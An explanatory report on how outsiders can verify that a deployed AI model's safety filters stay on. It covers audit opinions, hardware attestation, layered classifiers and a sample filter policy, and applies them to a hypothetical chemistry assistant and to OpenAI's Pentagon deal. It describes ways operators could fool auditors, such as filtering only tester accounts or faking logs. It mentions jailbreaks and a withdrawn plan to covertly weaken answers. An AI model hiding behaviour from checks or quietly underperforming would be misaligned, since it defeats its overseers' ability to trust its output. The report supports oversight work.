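# Third-Party Attestation That a Deployed AI Model's Safety Filters Remain Enabled

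## What is being certified, by whom, and for whom

A safety filter is any component that screens an AI model's inputs, outputs or internal activity and can block, reroute or flag a request. Companies that run models for others may have to keep such filters on because of a licence, a law or their own promise. In third-party attestation, someone other than the company checks whether the filter is still on and certifies the result for people who cannot check for themselves. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) lists AI users, policymakers, investors and insurers among those who need reliable ways to verify that promised safeguards exist and to notice when they do not.

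### A chemistry assistant in month seven

In a hypothetical case, a small firm sells a chemistry assistant to university laboratories and manufacturers. The firm licenses the underlying model from its developer and runs it on machines rented from a cloud provider. The licence requires every request to pass through a hazard classifier, a smaller model that the developer also supplies. The classifier estimates how likely it is that a request seeks help making something dangerous, such as a nerve agent, and the assistant refuses if the estimate exceeds a set threshold.

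The firm switched the classifier on at launch. In month seven, the developer, a regulator and several customers ask within a few weeks of each other whether it is still on. The developer is deciding whether to renew the licence, the regulator has received a complaint that the assistant answered a question it should have refused, and the customers want a statement for their own safety files. The firm tells them all yes, and may well believe it, but none of them can see the firm's servers.

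Real licences contain conditions of this kind. Under the October 2025 version of the Open Model License Agreement from NVIDIA, the chip maker, a licensee automatically loses its rights if it disables a safety guardrail in the model, or makes it less effective, without a "substantially similar" replacement appropriate to its use. The clause also covers a guardrail's hyperparameters, which would include settings such as a blocking threshold. The agreement has no provision for how NVIDIA would find out about a breach, so a licensee can lose its rights without anyone outside the licensee's organisation knowing, and possibly without anyone inside knowing either. If the licensee has substituted its own filter, somebody still has to judge whether it is similar enough.

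### The parties and their secrets

Any attempt to settle the question involves six roles. One company can hold two of them. For example, a laboratory that sells access to its own model is both developer and deployer.

| Party | Role in the example | What it can see | What it would rather keep private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Trained the model, supplies the classifier, wrote the licence | Its own model and classifier, but not the live service | The model's weights; the classifier's weak spots |
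| Deployer | The chemistry firm | Settings, logs and every conversation | Its instructions to the model, its customer list, its outages and exemptions |
| Cloud provider | Rents out the machines | Which machines run and when; also the data on them, unless special hardware shuts it out | Its own infrastructure and its other customers |
| Auditor | Checks the firm's claim | Whatever the firm shows, plus whatever the auditor can test | Its test questions and sampling plan |
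| Regulator | Enforces any legal duty | Complaints, and records that the law lets it demand | The complainant's name; open investigations |
| User | A chemist at a customer's laboratory | Their own questions and the answers | Those questions, which may describe unpublished research |

There are good reasons for some of this secrecy. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) calls it unrealistic to make companies run their AI agents openly for public audit, because the system prompt (the standing instructions a deployer gives the model) is proprietary. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) addresses the same difficulty for a public agency that uses a model to help score research proposals. Applicants who knew the scoring rubric in detail would tailor their proposals to it, but applicants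 and auditors have a fair claim to know that the agency used the rubric it declared.

The chemistry firm is in much the same position. Most of its users don't want the filter to get in their way, and a very few are the people it is meant to stop. Publishing the classifier and its threshold would let those few practice evading it on a private copy, but if the firm publishes nothing, everyone else has to take the firm's word that the filter is on.

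Other industries handle this with independent auditors, who read confidential material and publish a conclusion that outsiders can use. Brundage and colleagues want the same for the companies that train the most capable models, but they warn that an accurate conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks as the system changes. The warning applies to deployers too. An auditor who inspected the chemistry firm at launch knows little about the state of its filters in month seven, since an engineer can change a settings file in an afternoon.

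### Two meanings of "attestation"

Accountants and computer engineers both speak of attestation, and they give the attester opposite roles.

*AT Section 101*, a standard of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the US body that oversees auditors, covers accountants' reports on something for which another party is responsible. The accountant may not take on that party's role. The subject can be non-financial, such as a system or process. The report can cover either a point in time or a period, and the choice matters here because a report on the classifier as of July 1 does not cover June.

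The auditor usually signs an opinion on whether the responsible party's assertion is "fairly stated", in the wording of the practitioners' guide *AT-C 205 Examination Engagements*. The chemistry firm's managers would assert in writing that the classifier ran on every request from January to July, and the auditor would then give an opinion on that assertion.

The PCAOB also tells accountants to turn down work where the criteria are so vague that competent people could not reach reasonably consistent measurements. The word "enabled" alone comes close to failing that test, because the claim has five parts: the filter is the approved one, it runs on the request, it runs on all the requests it should cover, it does so throughout the period, and it still stops what it should. With those parts defined, an opinion on a safety filter would not be especially unusual. Demand for opinions on non-financial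 subjects, including cybersecurity, has grown enough that the US accounting profession has proposed a broad revision of its attestation standards. According to the Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed attestation changes* (2026), the revision would, if adopted, apply to engagements that begin on or after June 15, 2029.

For engineers, the attester is the machine under examination. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *RFC 9334*, a reference document of the Internet Engineering Task Force, define three main roles:

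- The attester produces evidence about itself.
- The verifier compares that evidence with expected values and with a policy, and issues a result.
- The relying party uses the result to decide something, such as whether to go on doing business with the attester.

The analogy is a passport. A citizen (the attester) hands a birth certificate to the passport office (the verifier), and the immigration desk (the relying party) accepts the passport without examining the birth certificate. In the chemistry case, the server that runs the classifier is the attester, the auditor's software could be the verifier, and the developer, the regulator and the customers are the relying parties. Any relying party could also verify the evidence directly. An endorser, typically the chip's manufacturer, vouches for the ability of the server's chip to collect and sign that evidence.

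An accountant may not let an audited firm attest to its own controls, but technical attestation is designed to have the audited machine do the attesting. This works only to the extent that the firm cannot control what the machine signs.

The two senses are easy to confuse. The entry by the research organisation RAND on *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* uses "attestation" both for technical assurances about a system and for documents recording a company's approval of a model's use. A customer who reads "our safety filters are independently attested" in a brochure cannot tell which is meant. Using two separate terms avoids the problem. An *audit opinion* is a human auditor's signed judgement that a claim about an organisation's controls is fairly stated. *Hardware attestation* is a statement, signed by a chip or a cloud platform, identifying the program loaded into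 a protected environment. An audit opinion can cover exemptions, staffing and motive, but it depends on what people show the auditor. Hardware attestation identifies the program exactly but does not show whether the program is any good. Bicakci makes the same distinction for grant scoring, where hardware attestation can show that the declared model processed the unaltered proposal but not that the score was fair.

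### Hashes, signatures and protected hardware

Hardware attestation rests on four ideas, none of which needs any mathematics to follow.

A *cryptographic hash* is a short string that a fixed procedure computes from a file of any size. The same file always gives the same string, and changing a single character gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash, so two people can check that they have the same classifier by comparing hashes, without sending each other the file.

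A *digital signature* is a value that a signer computes from a document with a private key. Anyone who has the matching public key can confirm that the private key produced the signature and that the document has not changed since it was signed, but not that what the document says is true.

A *trusted execution environment* (TEE) is an area of a computer that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine. The processor encrypts the area's memory, so neither the operating system nor the hypervisor (the software a cloud provider uses to divide one machine among many customers) can read it. The chemistry firm could start the classifier inside a TEE but should not be able to alter it afterwards.

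A *measurement* is a hash of the program that the TEE loads. The hardware puts the measurement into a statement and signs it with a key that the deployer does not hold. A verifier then compares it with the expected value for the approved version, which in the example the developer could publish. (Tying that statement to one particular live answer takes further steps.)

Jin and colleagues built such a system on Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's version of a TEE, and tested it by tampering with it. When they changed a line of the filter's code, the measurement failed to match in all 10 attempts. Changing a random byte of the signed statement invalidated the signature in all 100 attempts, and altering the response on its way to the user produced a hash mismatch in all 100. These are simple attacks, carried out by the people who built the system, so they confirm little more than that the parts work as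 intended. The verifier also still has to trust Amazon to measure the code correctly and protect the signing keys. In the chemistry case, the verifier would have to trust the cloud provider, whose paying customer is the firm under examination.

### Four kinds of deployer

Suppose that in month seven the classifier is not, in fact, running on every request. Quite different firms could be behind that.

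**A firm misconfigures the filter.** In month five, an engineer adds servers to cope with demand and copies an old settings file in which the classifier's address is blank. When the software gets no response from the classifier, it proceeds anyway. Everyone at the firm believes the filter is on and says so honestly.

A firm may cut its safety filter to save money or reduce delay. In the ordinary, non-TEE version of their setup, Jin and colleagues measured an average of 421 milliseconds for Llama Guard 3, an openly available safety classifier, and 2,050 for generating the response, so screening added about a fifth to the wait. A heavier filter that checked factual claims by searching the web took almost 16 seconds, for responses that took under two. A manager facing complaints about speed might switch the classifier off at peak hours and mean to restore it later. *AS 2401*, the PCAOB's standard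 on fraud in financial audits, describes a similar pattern in which fraudulent reporting may begin without a grand plan, as managers tell themselves that a misstatement is temporary and that they will correct it when results improve.

**A firm may yield to a customer.** For example, a large pharmaceutical company might complain that the classifier keeps blocking legitimate work on toxic compounds, and a salesperson might promise it an exemption in a side letter. The filter would stay on for everyone else. The exemption is not a breach if the licence allows it, so what matters is whether the developer agreed to it and whether anyone recorded it where an auditor would look. The PCAOB warns that auditors may fail to discover undisclosed side agreements. Where auditors suspect manipulated revenue, it suggests, among other remedies, asking customers directly whether such agreements exist.

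A deceptive firm runs the classifier for accounts that look like a tester's and skips it for the rest. It logs a plausible hazard score for every request, inventing scores for the requests it didn't classify.

Auditors distinguish fraud from error by intent, and by that test only the misconfiguring firm has made an error. The cost-cutting firm and the obliging firm each took a shortcut deliberately, but they may not have lied to anyone yet. Either firm lies once a manager who knows about the shortcut signs the statement that the classifier covers every request, even if nobody has touched the software since.

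An auditor who asks for the settings file and a day of logs can see the blank address at the misconfiguring firm. At the cost-cutting firm, the auditor will probably find the gap if the day includes a peak hour and nobody has removed the evidence. The pharmaceutical company's exemption may be in a separate customer record that the auditor never thought to request. The deceiving firm passes the check by handing over the file from a test server and logs produced for the audit.

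Testing from outside is also better at detecting accidental faults than deliberate deception. If a misconfiguration lets a random 2% of requests past a classifier that otherwise works perfectly, a tester who sends 150 hazardous requests has about a 95% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰). This works because the fault affects the tester's requests at the same rate as anyone else's. But if a firm recognises the tester's account and filters it faithfully while leaving other accounts unfiltered, the chance is zero, even with 150,000 requests.

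The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board recognizes this asymmetry in *International Standard on Auditing 240 (Revised)* (2025), which takes effect for periods beginning on or after December 15, 2026. The board accepts that auditors are more likely to miss fraud than error. The risk is higher still when managers commit the fraud, because they can manipulate records and override the controls that would stop their staff. The board adds that procedures that find errors may not find fraud. The standard covers company accounts, but its reasoning also applies to safety filters because it depends only on who controls the evidence. A deployer's managers control the settings, the logs and the employees who answer the auditor's questions.

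Hardware attestation appeals to people who worry that a firm might deceive them, because it provides one piece of evidence that the firm's managers don't control. Certifying a whole organisation against deceit requires several such pieces and is a much larger job. Brundage and colleagues grade audits of AI companies on four levels of assurance, and the auditor can rule out material deception by the company only at the highest level. They judge the top two levels not yet feasible, technically or organisationally. The lowest level, which they call the peak of current practice, relies most heavily on information from the company itself.

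## Why a safety filter is not one fixed component

The chemistry firm's licence names a single classifier, but larger services often screen requests in several places. Their operators can change one of these filters without changing the others, so confirming that one is on doesn't show that the rest are. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has described its own arrangement in enough detail to examine each layer.

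### Six layers

The most basic layer is the training that teaches a model to decline dangerous requests. Its effect is stored somewhere in the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it up, so nobody can hash the refusals separately. A hash of the whole weights file shows whether the file has changed, but not whether the change weakened the refusals or affected something unrelated, such as the model's French. Anthropic relied on such training as part of its baseline protection for every model before Claude Opus 4, which came out in May 2025. The developer can change this layer by training the model further, and so can anyone else with a copy of the weights, including the chemistry firm in the example.

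The system prompt is a text file written by whoever runs the product. It is easy to hash and even easier to edit. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two models released in June 2026, reports that the models had become worse at some conversations about suicide and self-harm and had room to improve in parts of child safety. Anthropic largely dealt with both problems by updating the system prompt of claude.ai, its own chat site, and left retraining for later models. A firm that uses the same model through Anthropic's programming interface (API) writes its own system prompt, so it would not get the fix automatically.

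Classifiers like the chemistry firm's are separate models that read what goes into the main model, what comes out, or both. Each has its own file with its own hash, and normally only the developer retrains it. But the server's operator can usually change the threshold, which may be in a settings file, and can also choose how much the classifier reads. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* says the checks on Fable 5 cover everything the model reads, including memory, attached files and search results. An operator could run the same classifier on only the latest message, which would let a user hide the dangerous part of a request in an attachment.

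Developers adjust a safety filter's thresholds in the ordinary course of development. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) introduced Anthropic's method of the same name, which trains classifiers from a written set of rules. An earlier version blocked too many harmless requests, so Anthropic recalibrated the thresholds, among other changes. The improved system increased the refusal rate by 0.38% on a sample of 5,000 real conversations.

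A probe reads activations, the intermediate numbers that the main model computes internally as it processes text. A *linear* probe multiplies each activation by a fixed number and adds up the results. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) trained a linear probe on activations from every layer of Claude Sonnet 4 and set its threshold so that it refused 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. The probe is a small file that anyone with a copy can hash, but it is useful only with the model it was built for. If the chemistry firm retrained the main model, the probe might become inaccurate on the new activations while its hash stayed the same. And since only the party running the model has the activations, nobody else can run the probe on live traffic.

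Anthropic combines the two methods in Fable 5's cybersecurity filter. A probe screens all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a classifier, and the two results together determine whether to block. An operator who raised the probe's threshold would therefore reduce the traffic that reaches the classifier, without changing the classifier's file or settings.

Some services send a flagged request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. An auditor can hash the settings that control this rerouting, but how well it protects against misuse depends on the model that receives the request and on that model's own filters. Customers and users can also change some of these settings. Through the API, Anthropic blocks a flagged request to Fable 5 unless the customer has set up a fallback. In Claude's apps, the request goes to an Opus model and the user sees a notice, but users can turn off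 automatic switching, in which case a flagged request pauses the conversation. An auditor who saw that switch set to "off" might wrongly conclude that the filter was off too.

*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) describes the objection to one of Fable 5's original safeguards, which would identify requests for help in building the most advanced AI models and "limit effectiveness" without telling the user. Anthropic replaced this with a visible fallback within days of the launch (Fortune, 2026). The original version would have been very hard to check from outside, because a deliberately weakened answer looks much like a poor one.

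The last layer is monitoring after the fact. It comes too late to stop an answer, but it can lead the operator to close an account or repair a classifier. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) notes that monitoring classifiers can outperform real-time ones because they can take longer to run. An auditor can hash the detection software, but the hash doesn't cover the staff who read its alerts or the outside firms that watch criminal forums. Whoever holds the conversation records also controls much of this layer. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announces a scheme that stores the data in cloud infrastructure controlled by the business customer, including any evidence of that customer's own misuse.

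### One set of weights, two products

Anthropic launched Fable 5 for general use on June 9, 2026, and on the same day offered Mythos 5 to a small group of vetted organisations that defend critical software. Anthropic says the two models have the same weights but different safeguards.

The difference is large for some tasks. In an Anthropic test of turning known Firefox crashes into working attacks, Mythos 5 with safeguards off succeeded in 221 of 250 trials (88.4%). Claude Opus 4.8, the older model that received Fable 5's flagged cybersecurity requests, succeeded in 8.8%. Anthropic published no separate cybersecurity scores for Fable 5 because, it said, the classifiers fired consistently and left the model performing almost identically to Opus 4.8. Someone who proved which weights a server had loaded would still not know which of the two success rates applied to it.

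A customer with ordinary questions could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5 for weeks without being able to tell which it was. Anthropic's launch announcement said that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no fallback, and that in those sessions the model performed effectively as well as Mythos 5. The API gives the two products separate names, but these are only the operator's labels for configurations.

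Anthropic's descriptions of the difference between Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are not quite consistent either. Its guide for programmers, *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, states that Mythos 5 does not include Fable 5's safety classifiers, but the launch announcement says the safeguards are lifted "in some areas", which for the first customers meant cybersecurity. The announcement also describes a planned programme that would give biologists the model without the biology and chemistry filters but with the cybersecurity ones. That would make at least three configurations of the same weights, and an auditor would need to know which one a given customer was supposed to have.

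Copying a model's weights does not copy its safety filters. Anthropic gives this as one reason for guarding the weights closely, because a thief who obtained them could run the model without any of the protections around it. A licensed deployer that runs its own copy could technically do much the same, and only the licence restricts it.

### Two approved versions at once

Fable 5's filters changed at least three times in its first two months. The first was the switch to a visible fallback for requests about building advanced AI. The second came after Amazon researchers reported a way around the cybersecurity safeguards. The US government imposed export controls on June 12 after learning of the report, and Anthropic suspended both models. Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a new classifier. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier blocks the reported technique in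 over 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often.

The third change was to the biology classifier. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, knowing this would frustrate legitimate users. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), it then rewrote the classifier's rules, retrained it, and checked that it still generally triggered on harmful content and on research with both peaceful and military uses. In the company's own testing, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%.

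The new classifier reached customers at different times. Anthropic's help page dates the update to August 6, 2026 on Claude, the Claude apps and its own developer platform, and lists Amazon Bedrock, Claude Platform on AWS, Google Cloud Vertex AI and Microsoft Foundry as "to follow". So for a time two versions of the biology classifier were live under one product name, and Anthropic had approved both. Fable 5 might have answered a question about a blood test on claude.ai while the older classifier blocked the same question on Amazon Bedrock, with both services working as intended.

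An outsider cannot easily tell how long this lasted, because the notice gives no date for the other platforms. A version of the page that also refers to September 2026 still listed them as "to follow", so either the rollout took more than three weeks or nobody had updated the notice.

An auditor with a single expected hash would have reported a violation on one group of platforms or the other, although neither had broken a rule. Accepting every version Anthropic ever approved would be no better, because a deployer could stay indefinitely on an old classifier with a known vulnerability. Each version on the approved list therefore needs an expiry date.

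Later releases have continued the pattern. Fable 5.1 allows some searching for software vulnerabilities but is otherwise meant to block the same risky exchanges as Fable 5. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that in early testing Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1. Anthropic, which supplied the figure, says the safeguards are as robust as before. They may be, but either a more precise filter or a more lenient one would block fewer requests.

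### When "off" is allowed

A service can skip its classifiers for some requests and still work as intended. Anthropic's 2025 report describes users with a legitimate business need who could use models without the real-time classifiers restricting the output. Staff vetted each organisation by hand for legitimacy, compliance with Anthropic's policies and information security.

The report lists abuse of such exemptions among the ways an attacker might get help with a weapon. In practice, anyone who holds an exempt laboratory's access key can use its exemption. Anthropic pays outside firms to look for leaked keys, particularly those belonging to exempt organisations.

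Exemptions have since become more finely graded. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* directs security teams to one verification programme and life scientists to another. The life sciences programme gives its members more permissive safeguards for biology-related work, so a verified biologist's request may well pass through a different filter from everyone else's.

Evaluators also want filters off to find out what a model could do if the filters failed. Anthropic states that the cybersecurity results in its June 2026 system card come from Mythos 5 with safeguards off. Those results include work by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, although the institute says in its own summary only that it had access to early checkpoints (versions of the model saved during training). For some chemical and biological tests, Anthropic went further and supplied a "helpful-only" version of the model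 with the harmlessness safeguards removed. Governments also test with filters on. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation examined both the old and the new safeguards around Fable 5's return in July.

An auditor who finds unscreened requests in the chemistry firm's logs therefore has to match each one to an exemption and check that the exemption had not expired and that whoever granted it had the authority to do so.

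### When "on" means little

A classifier in flag-only mode scores every request and logs the score, but never blocks the answer. An engineer might reasonably run a new classifier this way for a week or two to see how many harmless requests it would block. If nobody then turns blocking on, the firm can still truthfully say that the classifier runs on every request, and support this with a complete log.

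A check can also finish too late to keep harmful text from the user, because many chat services display an answer as the model writes it. Anthropic's help page says that a block can arrive midstream, and that the customer pays for the text streamed before it. If that text was the first half of a set of instructions, it may already include the part the user needed.

In a long task, a safety filter may not flag misuse until many turns have passed. Anthropic ran 410 attempts to exploit flaws in V8, the component of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of them, after an average of 27 turns. That was fairly early, since each attempt could last up to 300 turns, but a model blocked at that point could already have done a good deal of work.

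The simplest way to weaken a filter is to raise its threshold. Suppose customers of the chemistry firm complain about false alarms, and an engineer raises the hazard classifier's threshold from 0.50 to 0.80. The developer has a fixed test set of 200 hazardous requests and 1,000 ordinary chemistry questions. The blocking rate at any threshold is the share of hazardous requests that score above that threshold.

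| Hypothetical result | Threshold 0.50 | Threshold 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous requests blocked | 190 of 200 (95%) | 120 of 200 (60%) |
| Ordinary questions blocked | 40 of 1,000 (4%) | 6 of 1,000 (0.6%) |
| Hash of the code (shortened) | a41f | a41f |
| Hash of the classifier's weights (shortened) | 7c09 | 7c09 |

Seventy hazardous requests score between the two thresholds, and all of them now get through. If attempts are independent, someone who tries three hazardous requests has a 14% chance of getting at least one past the old setting (1 − 0.95³) and a 78% chance with the new one (1 − 0.60³). The change still looks like an improvement to the engineer, because false alarms fall by 85%.

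Hashing the settings file too would expose the change, but the hash would also change if the engineer had only renamed a log folder. Retraining a classifier changes its weights and therefore its hash, yet Anthropic said in its August update that the new version still generally triggered on harmful content. Somebody has to run the test set again to learn whether a changed filter protects as well as the old one.

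Test results also have to come from the version in use. Before its 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic invited the public to try to get eight questions about chemical weapons past an earlier set of classifiers. Of the 339 people who succeeded on the first question, only four managed all eight, and each of the four needed at least an estimated 33 hours. That is decent evidence about the earlier classifiers, but Anthropic cautions that the ones it deployed might be less robust, because they were smaller and it was aiming for fewer false alarms.

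### The claim in five parts

The claim that a filter is enabled has five parts, and each needs an exact definition. This working division does not come from any standard or law.

- *Identity*: the filter in use, including its files, code, threshold and other settings, is one that the filter policy approves on that date.
- *Execution*: this filter processed the particular request in question.
- *Coverage*: it processed every request that the policy does not exempt, whatever the account, server or platform.
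- *Continuity*: all of this held throughout the period, including the hours when nobody was checking.
- *Effect*: the service still stops what the policy requires it to stop.

Proof that the classifier screened one user's answer is evidence of execution and perhaps identity, but not evidence that it screened the next customer's answer. The engineer who copied the old settings file to new servers caused a coverage failure, since the original servers were unaffected. The manager who switches the classifier off at peak hours breaks continuity. Flag-only mode and late checks leave the first four parts intact but defeat the fifth. The threshold change also defeats the fifth, and it breaches identity as well if the policy specifies a threshold. If the policy gives only the hashes of the code and weights, the firm still technically complies with the identity rule.

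### A filter policy for the chemistry assistant

A filter policy turns these definitions into rules that an auditor can test. For the chemistry firm, it might read as follows.

| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Identity | The firm uses a classifier version from the developer's signed list, which gives each version's hash and expiry date. An old version expires 14 days after its replacement appears, or after 24 hours if the developer marks the replacement as urgent. The threshold is 0.50 or lower. The main model's weights and the system prompt match hashes that the developer has approved. |
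| Execution | The classifier scores the user's message, the earlier conversation, any attached files and any search results before the model answers. It scores the complete draft answer before the user sees any of it. |
| Coverage | These rules apply on every server and to every account, including test accounts, retries and requests that the firm passes to another model. The developer may exempt a named account from blocking, in writing, for a stated purpose and for at most 90 days. The classifier still scores that account's requests. Evaluators who need the classifier off use a separate server that has no customers. |
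| Continuity | The policy runs from January 1 to December 31. If the classifier returns no score within two seconds, the assistant refuses. The firm records each change to the filter, with the time and the names of the two people who approved it. It reports any unauthorised gap to the developer within 24 hours of discovery. |
| Effect | The assistant refuses whenever a score exceeds the threshold, unless the account is exempt. Each month, and after every change, the auditor sends the developer's 200 hazardous test requests to the live service, which must refuse at least 180. The auditor also reports how many of the 1,000 ordinary questions it refused. |

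Some of these rules have drawbacks for the firm. Users will have to wait for the whole answer instead of watching it appear, so the firm might reasonably ask to have each paragraph checked and released separately. Under the two-second rule, the assistant stops answering whenever the classifier breaks, but this also makes accidents hard to miss. The servers with the blank classifier address would have refused every question, and customers would probably have complained the same day.

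The identity rule refers to a list because classifiers sometimes need urgent repair. Anthropic says it can often adjust its classifiers within one to ten days to deal with a newly discovered weakness. If the licence fixed a single hash, installing such a repair would put the chemistry firm in breach until the parties amended the contract.

The drawback of that flexibility is that the developer decides what counts as approved. It could release a more lenient classifier to reduce complaints, and the firm would comply with the identity rule by installing it. The minimum of 180 refusals guards against this, as long as the developer cannot lower the number or replace the test set on its own.

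## Filters run by the developer or the cloud instead of the deployer

The chemistry firm can leave its hazard classifier off, by accident or on purpose, because it runs the classifier itself. The simplest remedy is to have someone else run it. The developer could keep the model and the classifier on its own servers and have the firm's application send requests to them, or a cloud provider could host both. Whoever runs the classifier could then use its own records to tell a regulator that the classifier was on, without relying on the firm's word.

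### Where a bypass would have to occur

Suppose the developer hosts both. A chemist's question then goes through five steps.

| Step | Who controls it | How a request could escape the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The application adds the system prompt and any attached files, and sends the request with the firm's access key. | The firm | The application sends the question to a different model, or cuts the part of the conversation that makes it look dangerous. |
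| 2. The developer's gateway (the server that receives requests) checks the key and looks up the account's rules. | The developer | The account has an exemption it shouldn't have, or somebody has stolen an exempt key. |
| 3. The classifier scores the request, and the gateway refuses it or passes it to the model. | The developer | The classifier does not respond and the gateway passes the request on anyway, or an engineer's test route reaches the model directly. |
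| 4. The model drafts an answer and the classifier scores the draft. | The developer | The gateway releases text before the classifier has finished. |
| 5. The application shows the chemist the answer or the refusal. | The firm | The application responds to a refusal by asking an unfiltered model. |

The engineer who copied an old settings file could no longer switch the classifier off, because the firm's settings would not contain the classifier's address. But the firm still controls which questions are sent to the developer and what its users see in reply. The developer can truthfully state that every request it received under the firm's key went through the classifier, but not that every question the firm's users asked did.

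An auditor can compare the number of questions in the application's records with the number of requests the developer billed for. If the records show 120,000 questions in July and the developer billed for 96,000 requests, a fifth of the questions did not reach the developer. The firm would have to explain the gap, which may have an innocent cause, such as stored answers to common questions. The comparison fails if the firm falsifies its own count.

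The arrangement also shifts trust to the developer, which may want fewer complaints about false alarms as much as the deployer does. Special hardware can reduce the need for that trust by letting a gateway prove which filter it ran. In this example, the developer and the deployer are at least different companies. When a laboratory sells its own model directly to the final customer, the same company vouches for the filter and earns the revenue.

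### OpenAI and the Department of War

OpenAI made such an arrangement in February 2026 with the US Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) sets out three "red lines" for using the company's models on classified networks: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions, such as a "social credit" system.

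OpenAI says it will deploy its models only through the cloud and run the "safety stack" itself. It says it will not supply models without guardrails or safety training, and it will not put any models on edge devices (hardware in the field, such as a drone). Engineers and safety researchers with security clearances will work with the government. According to OpenAI, this setup will let it "independently verify that these red lines are not crossed", partly by running and updating classifiers.

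This arrangement has some real benefits. The Department cannot remove the filter because it does not have a copy of the model, and OpenAI can repair a weak classifier without waiting for the customer to install anything. Tillipman (2026) criticizes the agreement as a whole in *Military AI Policy by Contract* but accepts that the safety stack may be its most meaningful protection. A filter can stop an act that a contract would usually only remedy afterward.

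However, "verify" is too strong a word for what a classifier can do. Suppose an analyst pastes in 10,000 rows of phone locations and asks which phones were near a certain building on three dates. The classifier can read the rows and the question, but it probably can't tell whether the phones belong to Americans, how the government got the data, or under what legal authority the analyst is working. OpenAI's contract language, as amended on March 2, says that the system "shall not be intentionally used" for domestic surveillance of US persons, but a classifier can't reliably infer intention from a prompt.

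Weapons raise a similar problem. A model may return a set of coordinates, but any review by an officer before anyone fires happens after the answer has left OpenAI's servers. OpenAI replies that fully autonomous weapons would need a model on an edge device, which the agreement doesn't permit. That restriction rules out a weapon with the model on board, but does not by itself rule out one that takes instructions from a remote model over a network. For that case, OpenAI would depend on the contract, its own staff and any signs of that use in the requests.

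OpenAI can therefore verify that it screened the requests it served and blocked those its classifiers recognised as forbidden. The rest of the claim depends on the contract, which permits "all lawful purposes" subject to conditions that mostly refer to existing law and Department policy.

Tillipman asks what happens if the safety stack blocks a use that the law allows. OpenAI says it retains full discretion over the stack, but she points to a January memo in which Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Department to use models "free from usage policy constraints" that might limit lawful military applications. She reads this as covering technical guardrails as well as contract terms. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees he hoped to have models good enough that the government would work with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them". He also expected at least one competitor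 to offer to do whatever the government wanted. An auditor therefore has good reason to ask who approved each change to the filter, although none of this proves that OpenAI will weaken it.

Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* adds that the Department could probably get past the filter, because researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute had reported that they could find universal jailbreaks (general-purpose ways around the safeguards) for all AI systems. It also disputes a claim by Katrina Mulligan, who leads OpenAI's national security partnerships, that the Department had no legal authority to analyse commercially available data on Americans in bulk. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which is part of the Department, told Congress in 2021 that it bought bulk smartphone location data and did not think it needed a warrant.

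Mulligan later conceded to Transformer that OpenAI could not stop an agency from buying such data, but she maintained that the contract banned mass domestic surveillance as a binding condition of use. Her colleague Boaz Barak said that both sides shared this interpretation, but neither he nor Mulligan pointed to a clause. The March 2 amendment answered part of the criticism by expressly covering commercially acquired personal data. OpenAI also says that the contract holds the Department to the relevant laws and policies as they stood at signing, and that it could terminate the contract if the Department broke the terms. Tillipman objects that the misuse would already have happened by then.

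Outsiders cannot settle any of this because they don't have the contract. Alan Rozenshtein, a former Justice Department lawyer, says in The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026) that only releasing the contract would clarify matters. When one member of the public asked, Mulligan replied that she did not agree she was obliged to share contract language.

A freedom-of-information lawsuit has since produced some of the paperwork but has not settled the dispute. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes a heavily redacted contract amendment in which the Pentagon asks OpenAI for a model with "minimal refusal rates". A separate document, which both parties signed on February 6, indicates that OpenAI agreed to a version of that amendment. OpenAI says the released text was an earlier draft, that it rejected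 the wording, and that the executed contract doesn't include it. A government lawyer first confirmed that the released text was the signed version, then withdrew this within hours, after Biddle had contacted OpenAI.

OpenAI may well be right about the draft, but even the government's own lawyer was unsure which text was final, and an auditor has to know the rules before checking whether anyone followed them. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI restated the three red lines in July, but a restatement by one of the parties gives an outsider nothing new to test. OpenAI uses "independently" to mean without relying on the Department, not that anyone independent of OpenAI does the verifying.

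### Guardrails that an administrator can force onto every call

Commercial clouds document their filter controls in much more detail. Amazon Bedrock, which runs models from several developers, offers configurable filters called Guardrails that can screen for harmful content, denied topics, particular words and sensitive personal information. Guardrails are separate from any filter the developer supplies, such as the classifiers that come with Fable 5 on Bedrock.

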